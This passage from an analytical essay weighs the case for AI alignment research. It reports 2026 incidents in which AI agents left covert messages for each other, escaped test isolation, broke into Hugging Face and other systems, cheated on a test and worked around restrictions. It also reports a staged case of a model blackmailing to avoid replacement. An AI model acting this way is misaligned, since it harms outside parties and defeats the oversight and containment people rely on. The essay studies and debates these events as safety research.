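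Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment research directly addresses only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AGI. The other four are misuse of aligned AGI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual loss of human control. Alignment research may make misuse easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that countries can influence whether their rivals race to build AGI, so it is less certain that somebody will build it anyway. The case for alignment research still holds, because it requires only a substantial chance that somebody will build AGI.

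### What AI agents did in 2026

Even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has to deal with the AI systems that already exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, got onto the internet, and told other agents how. Some then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also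 gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

The agents broke in because they were trying to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

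The harm was real but limited. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, ITPro reported, while OpenAI says the events didn't affect its own customers' data. Nobody was hurt. Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He is well placed to forecast what could come next, though his is only one person's forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

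OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how important those observations were, and the company restarted its tests. It detected the intrusion on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later (OpenAI, 2026). It then isolated the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

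Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it real access. This only partly excuses Claude, because when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. However, the models worked alone, stuck to their exercises, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. It found no others as serious in a later search of 481 million.

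Something similar happened when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages and came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form saying that it might have information.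 According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned about it in October, almost three months later.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these October cases minimal and attributes most of them to "persistence", a habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping. It notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains Claude. Southern (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

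Many of these incidents, including all the serious ones, happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. But a company that wants to know what its model can do has to test it without safeguards at some point, and OpenAI expects openly released models to soon be about as capable.

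The incidents support research into fairly specific faults much more than they support abstract theories of superintelligence. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It has also extended its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. A good part of the remedy is containment rather than alignment, since a properly isolated test would have kept the same badly behaved agents away from Hugging Face.

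### Making ordinary systems reliable

Most AI failures are less dramatic than a break-in. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worried that people had come to equate AI safety with existential risk, so they reviewed the field's published research in *AI Safety for Everyone*.

They searched two databases of scholarly papers for work that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on November 1, 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with safety, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 by the risk each addressed. The table lists the eight types of risk, starting with the one that had the most papers.

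| Type of risk | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted or mislabeled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see why a system made a decision |
| System misspecification | The designers misunderstood what the system had to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | A system does damage while learning by trial and error |
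| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the input or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behavior | An agent resists correction or tampers with its reward |

The largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, and the papers on existential risk belong to the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, though they don't want people to stop studying existential risk.

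The review's method makes this result more likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was bound to find many papers about noisy data. It also left out forums such as LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where people who worry about superintelligence often publish, as the review acknowledges. The search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with utopia, but it doesn't show what share of the field that research makes up.

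Much of this work also isn't alignment research in the narrow sense. An image classifier that fails on a blurry photograph doesn't fail because it has the wrong goal. The two categories closest to alignment, lack of control enforcement (which includes RLHF) and undesirable behavior, rank fourth and last. So the wish for reliable products is a strong reason to fund research on robustness, monitoring and instruction-following, but a weak reason to study how a superintelligence might deceive people.

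Some research helps both to make present-day systems safer and to reduce the risk of human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about extinction risk, points out that many principles relevant to human survival have analogues in present-day safety work. For example, a robot that lets people switch it off is useful in a warehouse, and the same property would matter enormously in an AGI.

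### Evidence for public decisions

Alignment research can be valuable even when it doesn't make any AI system safer. Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a new AI system. A safe system would bring benefits worth 10, a dangerous one would do harm worth 100, and the chance that it is dangerous is 20%. Allowing it is worth 8 − 20 = −12 on average, so the government should refuse, and nobody gets the benefits. Now suppose researchers develop a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. Allowing only systems that pass is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, so the government can now allow every safe system.

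A test that caught only half of the dangerous systems would be useless in this example, because allowing those that passed would still be worth −2. Tests therefore have to be good, which is harder to achieve with capable models. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how the test would grade them. A model that can do that could behave well only while it thinks somebody is grading it.

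Researchers also stage demonstrations of how models can fail. In 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reported that in one run the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair, and that blackmail or similar misconduct appeared in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Anthropic explains in a follow-up that once researchers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers and outside evaluators can measure similar failures and design safeguards against them.

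A staged scenario shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it will do it in an office. The 2026 incidents are better evidence of that because nobody planned them, and they affected decisions. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Amodei, who thinks slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, names the Hugging Face incident as one of two things that convinced him it makes sense now. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like its employees have. But these decisions were limited, and the companies mostly made them themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

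The need for evidence is a reason to test models, investigate incidents, and study what happens inside a model. It is also a reason against any training method that teaches a model to pass a test without fixing the fault, since such a method might look like progress but would remove the warning that the fault exists.

### Will today's fixes work on stronger models?

A common objection is that researchers are aligning the wrong systems. RLHF depends on people judging a model's answers, and they may not be able to tell whether 10,000 lines of code contain a hidden flaw. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that results from less capable systems often can't be shown to generalize to more powerful ones. If the results don't generalize, much current research will do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

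The blackmail tests offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says newer models no longer show the behavior, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic's follow-up reports substantial progress on the original tests but also describes four other kinds of failure, and in 2026 Claude models broke into real systems. The fix seems to have worked on the behavior researchers knew about, but it didn't prevent other kinds of misbehavior.

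OpenAI's findings are more worrying because the training itself was part of the problem. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried complicated ways of cheating, and the training reinforced this. Agents also sent each other unauthorized messages more often. OpenAI reports that cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable.

Defenders can reply that a general method may carry over even if a particular repair doesn't. Developers still use RLHF, for example, on models vastly more capable than GPT-3. Monitoring may carry over too. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the system with hindsight, so the next incident will be a harder and fairer test.

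How much the objection matters also depends on why people want the research. If the aim is to stop AI agents in 2026 from attacking servers, the fix only has to work in 2026.

### Would companies do the research anyway?

People pay for AI that does what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to make it reliable. According to this objection, a donor or government that funds such work mostly saves the companies money. Whether the work also speeds up AI is a separate dispute. The objection is fairly strong for instruction-following, where customers notice failures and switch to a competitor.

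The market incentive for safety is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Hugging Face's users and the Philadelphia police weren't the customers in these incidents. OpenAI had built good safeguards for its public products but hadn't extended them to the internal tests in which the agents went wrong. Its monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not those tests. This is roughly what one would expect from a market, since the public products had customers to protect.

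Companies may also drop research that has no immediate commercial use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team, which it disbanded in 2024. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent heavily on alignment and security, so embarrassment can lead companies to fund some research that would otherwise need public money. But embarrassment comes only after something has gone wrong, and preventing a catastrophe requires acting before it happens.

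Companies also have little financial incentive to publish evidence that their own products are dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal of it, to their credit, but governments would be unwise to rely on voluntary disclosure. Outside funding probably adds the most value in independent testing.

### Can alignment research succeed in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment for about two decades, thinks the field is very unlikely to succeed before somebody builds superintelligence. In 2024 it shifted its main focus from technical research to policy and public communication.

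MIRI starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, and don't understand much of what results. A system can behave well throughout training and still have goals that lead it to act very differently once it has more power. Engineers in most fields can learn from the first few disasters, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so a method for aligning it has to work the first time. AI capabilities keep improving while researchers look for such a method.

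Amodei replies that alignment research has become far more productive. He writes that AI systems in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive much, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

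The first half of this is convincing. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read how agents reasoned their way into an attack, how some refused, and how one dropped its objections when another told it to go ahead. Nobody could have collected such material in 2023. Amodei runs a company that builds these models, so it is convenient for him to believe that building them was useful for safety. But he also concludes that his company should slow down, which goes against its interests.

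The second half depends on how quickly research reduces risk, which nobody knows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If research halves it every year, two extra years bring it down to 12.5%. If research cuts it by only a tenth each year, it is still above 40% after two years, which few people would call greatly reduced. Amodei also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Alignment research can become more productive and still fall behind if capabilities advance faster.

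Some researchers hope that AI will close this gap by doing alignment research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe versions of this plan at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It might work, and AI's results in mathematics have made it more plausible. But a computer can check a proof, while an alignment method for superintelligence may be as hard to check as the superintelligence itself. People would have to judge the work of a system they didn't yet know they could trust.

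Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about whether dangerous systems will resemble the ones that researchers can study safely. If capabilities and misbehavior increase together gradually, researchers can apply what they learn from each incident to the next system, and the Hugging Face break-in taught them something while doing little harm. If a system strong enough to take over behaves unlike anything before it, those lessons may not help when they matter most. The incidents so far fit the first possibility better, since the agents did familiar things, such as cheating on a test, with greater skill. But this is weak evidence, because MIRI is worried about systems that are in a position to take over, and none has been yet.

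Even if MIRI is right, the research can still be valuable, because a small chance of preventing billions of deaths is worth a lot. A donor who accepted MIRI's odds might reasonably decide, though, that the money would do more good if spent on slowing AI down. Research that produces evidence can be valuable even if it doesn't solve alignment. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, its purpose is to show that nobody should build AGI.

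## Are safety warnings and alignment research mainly marketing?

Much of the evidence that AI systems can be dangerous comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI told the public how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its transcripts for similar cases. Some critics think the companies have a commercial reason to talk about danger, because safety warnings and the alignment research that goes with them mostly help the companies attract money, customers and favorable laws.

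Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Richard Seymour, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026). People who engage in criti-hype attack a technology while accepting and spreading its makers' claims about what it can do. For example, someone who warns that a social media company can control people's minds is also telling advertisers that its ads work.

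Criti-hype matters here because the utopian promise and the warning of catastrophe both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful, since only such an AI could cure most diseases or wipe out humanity. Seymour calls the fear of superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the hope for it. If the companies exaggerate how powerful AI will become, both predictions are less plausible.

In the earlier formula, such exaggeration mainly affects q, the chance that somebody builds AGI, which multiplies everything else. If q is 0.08 instead of the 0.8 in the worked example, the value of alignment research falls by 90%, compared with about 8% for leaving out utopia. Only the practical reason, which doesn't depend on AGI, would keep its full strength.

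### Four versions of the charge

Critics who call safety talk marketing may have any of four things in mind.

| Charge | Main audience | How it would help a company |
|---|---|---|
| Danger talk advertises power | Investors and business customers | If AI could end humanity, it can surely do office work |
| Danger talk distracts from present harms | Journalists, voters and legislators | Attention to extinction leaves less for lost jobs, copied work and water use |
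| Danger talk invites rules that shut out rivals | Governments | Small companies can't afford to comply |
| Visible safety work buys trust | Customers, regulators and job applicants | The company looks more responsible than its competitors |

Only the charge about trust is directly about alignment research. Critics call it safetywashing when the work contributes less to safety than the company suggests. The other three charges are about warnings, which a company could issue without doing any research.

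The charges are also hard to reconcile. Customers are unlikely to trust a product more because its maker says it might kill them, and strict rules could slow the growth that investors are paying for. A company might still gain in one way and lose in another, so each charge needs its own evidence.

Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, written before the events of autumn 2026, mocks the warnings by imagining Ford announcing that its popular F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the AI companies' position is, but it fits the advertising charge poorly. Ford's warning would badly hurt sales, whereas a warning about AI could work as an advertisement because the capability that makes AI dangerous is also what customers pay for.

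Even as marketing, a warning about misalignment would be a mixed advertisement, because anyone who believes it learns both that the product is very capable and that it may not do what its owner wants. A business that wants an assistant to answer its email has a good reason to avoid one that might break into another company's servers.

### The wave of warnings after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also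 wrote that many executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. That post had 24 million views within about two days.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Several heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

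Many sceptical essays followed. Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. He thinks people who consider themselves conscientious can even use the risk to justify building AI, by saying that somebody worse will build it if they don't.

He also rejects the theory behind the warnings. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that researchers who notice it behaving as if it had a goal mistakenly treat that goal as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. But the Hugging Face agents did something close to generating further goals when they took on tasks nobody had given them while trying to pass a test, and the break-in happened whether or not we call those tasks goals.

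*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the more modest claim that the risks can be real and the warnings can still help OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies that want to be worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

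In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that journalists treat Silicon Valley's employees as authorities on the fate of humanity because the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who create technologies beyond everyone else's understanding. He adds that the companies have promoted this myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. But Ball also lists Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking among those who gave the same warning about AI years ago, and neither worked for an AI company. The industry therefore probably didn't invent the warning, though it may well have made use of it.

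Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of AI agents "escaping" win press coverage and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, says the industry isn't a trustworthy source on where its own technology is heading. That is a good reason to look for other sources. For the break-in at Hugging Face, one such source is Hugging Face itself, which also reported the incident.

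Not everyone who doubts the warnings thinks they are marketing. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, dismisses the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) and thinks constant talk of it has made matters worse. But he defends Coxon against people who lied about his career or portrayed him as a political operative. Critics of the companies also disagree about the danger. Eight days before Seymour's essay appeared, the same magazine published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats the existential risks as real and concludes that people must take on the industry's concentrated power, which is not the response a company would want from marketing.

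### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls it "clearly false" that companies' safety warnings are a plot to advertise, distract or shut out rivals. He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those with one, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

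Alexander supports the first of these claims mainly with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. He says that most were academics with no company affiliation, that over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research.

The 2023 round of the same survey had similar results. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and worded the question about extinction in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Alexander's "over half" matches the top of that range. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question. On one version, the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

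Such numbers would mean little if mainly worried people had answered, and this selection effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a talk at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question before the event began.

Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to everyone they could contact who had published in six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received about $50. About 15% took part, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very intelligent machines, the median was still 5%. The median was also at least 5% in both industry and academia, which fits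 Alexander's claim that outsiders are worried too, but doesn't prove they are equally worried.

With a response rate of 15%, the results could still be biased, and some recipients may have recognized AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, as part of the AI safety community. If everyone who didn't reply saw no danger at all, only about 6% to 8% of the researchers contacted would give extinction a 10% chance or more. That assumption is far too extreme, but even this lower limit is over a thousand people.

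Respondents could also have absorbed their fears from the industry, as Ball's argument suggests, but the survey's history makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. In 2016, when OpenAI was no more than about a year old and Anthropic didn't exist, AI Impacts asked researchers about extremely bad outcomes, and the median answer was the same as in 2023.

The survey is much better evidence that researchers are worried than that their worry is justified. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls such vague notions a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses, but they are enough to answer the charge that companies made up the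 danger.

### Early warnings and costly resignations

Alexander's evidence about company leaders is strongest for Dario Amodei. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about the risk from superintelligence. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry. By 2017, he and Christiano made up OpenAI's whole safety team, and he was telling an interviewer that he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate.

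Alexander also cites a New Yorker account of a presentation that Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy adviser, gave to the company's executives around that time. Hedley proposed avoiding an arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. So at least one person responsible for the company's success didn't see safety as a sales strategy.

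Other people have risked or given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions too, according to Alexander. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. (Alexander writes that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but this was true only after he resigned.) Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award and did not work for a major AI company, turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

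All this makes deliberate deception a poor explanation. Kokotajlo was willing to give up his OpenAI shares, which he would have had reason to keep if he were trying to raise their value. However, people who quit over danger are bound to be among the most worried, since a researcher who finds the danger overblown has no reason to resign over it. This limits what the resignations reveal about opinion inside the companies, but it doesn't make the people who resigned less sincere.

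### Sincere people can still advertise

Seymour had already written that he doesn't doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. Serazio says his argument holds whether or not anyone intends the effect, and Ball thinks the industry believes its own myth. Alexander's evidence about sincerity is therefore a good answer to people who allege a conspiracy, but a much weaker answer to these three, who mainly claim that the warnings have a commercial effect.

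Investors can produce this effect without any deception. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies, and all of them say exactly what they believe. Investors prefer to fund the ones who think AI will transform the world. A few years later, the heads of the largest companies will mostly be people who make dramatic predictions. A similar process may have favored people who predicted danger as well as benefit, since Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the original case for founding OpenAI.

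A warning can be good for business and still be true. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as a company says. Suppose also that the company would warn people 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings help sales. After hearing a warning, this person should raise their estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the company would give the same warning whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 10%. A commercial motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to think the danger is smaller than one thought before.

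This means that sceptics and believers should both rely mostly on other evidence, such as the researcher survey and incidents that outsiders can confirm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. It would be strange for researchers to want this if marketing had shaped their views.

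### Do the warnings have the effects that critics describe?

Researchers could test the advertising charge directly by describing the same AI company to two similar groups of investors, including a warning about extinction for only one group, and comparing how much each would invest. Little of the evidence in the 2026 exchange comes from tests like this. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the open letter of March 2023 warned of profound risks. But AI also became far more capable in those years, which would have attracted investors anyway. The caption to Seymour's essay says that the warnings haven't hurt business, which is a much weaker claim than saying they have helped it.

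Serazio's own research suggests otherwise, at least for consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. When companies advertise to the public, they seem to promise help with everyday work rather than warn of disaster. Investors may respond to danger differently from television viewers. But LeCun's company is worth $3 billion by Alexander's account, so a founder can raise a lot of money without predicting disaster.

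One survey offers slight evidence that a company's caution can convince people its model is powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that those who expected this soon treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. These experts were forecasters rather than customers, and their inference may have been correct.

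The charge that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms has been better tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

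Polls after Coxon's resignation fit this result. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost the same share said this about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. Experts combine the worries too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them judged five risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. (A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this is a much lower bar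 than extinction.)

People may be able to worry about several things at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments and polls don't measure competition for either. Branko Marcetic suggests a further harm in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026). Exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and people who don't know the technology may accept its mistakes. This seems more serious than a shortage of newspaper space, but it applies more clearly to boasts than to warnings, since someone who has heard that AI systems deceive people has a reason to check their answers.

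### Would new rules shut out rivals?

Alexander considers this the most popular version of the charge. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, gives an example of it in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026). He thinks the AI risks worth worrying about are cheap hacking of fragile infrastructure and a few companies using fear to deny everyone else access to the technology.

Large AI companies could plausibly benefit from safety rules. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. The large company could dislike the expense and still benefit if the law drove out its competitors. A law that applied only to large developers would favor small ones instead, so it matters a lot which rules the companies ask for.

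In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Such tools would be a poor way to get rid of competitors, because they would restrict the companies at the frontier first and give slower rivals time to catch up. A badly designed agreement could still help the leaders if it froze every company at its current level, and a leading American company might welcome an agreement that held back Chinese companies.

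The signatories, incidentally, begin by saying that AI could help create a "dramatically better future", so the promise and the warning still travel together.

If companies meant to win protective rules from Washington, they had made little progress by October. Ortutay and Sanders write that President Trump had pushed back against a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that, to keep AI unregulated, industry insiders and political groups were spreading the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they had some influence on the White House. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI. People on each side accuse the other of serving the industry, and both can be partly right because different companies want different things from governments.

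### What safety has cost the companies

What companies give up is better evidence than what they say of whether they do safety work to win trust, because a company that only wants to look careful would say much the same things as one that cares about safety. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise of computing power for its superintelligence alignment team, which suggests that a company can get credit for an announcement without following through. OpenAI gave up much more by keeping its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face incident, so that decision is harder to explain as marketing.

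Anthropic gave up possible revenue when it withheld Mythos. Governments can also impose losses that a company didn't choose. In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. If officials acted because they believed the models were dangerous, Anthropic lost foreign customers because its products had a reputation for being dangerous.

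Costs like these are good evidence that safety is more than talk, but they don't settle whether it is also profitable. A company may accept a loss now to gain trust later, just as a shop may take back a faulty product at its own expense to keep a customer. A larger sacrifice is also more convincing, as the forecasters' reaction to Mythos suggests. From outside, a company that sincerely cares about safety may look the same for years as one that is investing in its reputation. The two would probably behave differently if safety work produced an embarrassing finding that the public didn't already know about.

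A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may have been such a case. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

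The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about marketing, because a company can sincerely support safety research and still punish people who mishandle confidential information. If the researchers' account is right, the dismissals count against the idea that companies welcome any talk of danger because it makes their products sound powerful. They would fit the charge about trust much better, since a company that wants safety research mainly for its reputation will want to control what outsiders hear about it.

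## Does alignment research speed up AI and give companies legitimacy?

Alignment research could do harm even if everyone who works on it is sincere. It may bring AGI sooner by making AI systems more useful, which brings companies more customers and investment. It may also make those companies look responsible, so that governments and the public are more willing to let them continue.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

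Arguments about whether alignment research speeds up AI usually focus on RLHF, which began as safety research and was later used in ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work, describes this history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought RLHF was among the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system, but he expected basic versions to run into trouble because people can't always judge an action's consequences and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. Most researchers he talked to instead thought the approach was impractical because human judgments cost too much, and as long as they believed that, they weren't interested in the deeper problems.

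So Christiano set out to show that it could work. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to start with feedback from real people rather than simulated feedback. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a first version for language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of his colleagues then applied it to them. InstructGPT came out of that work, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

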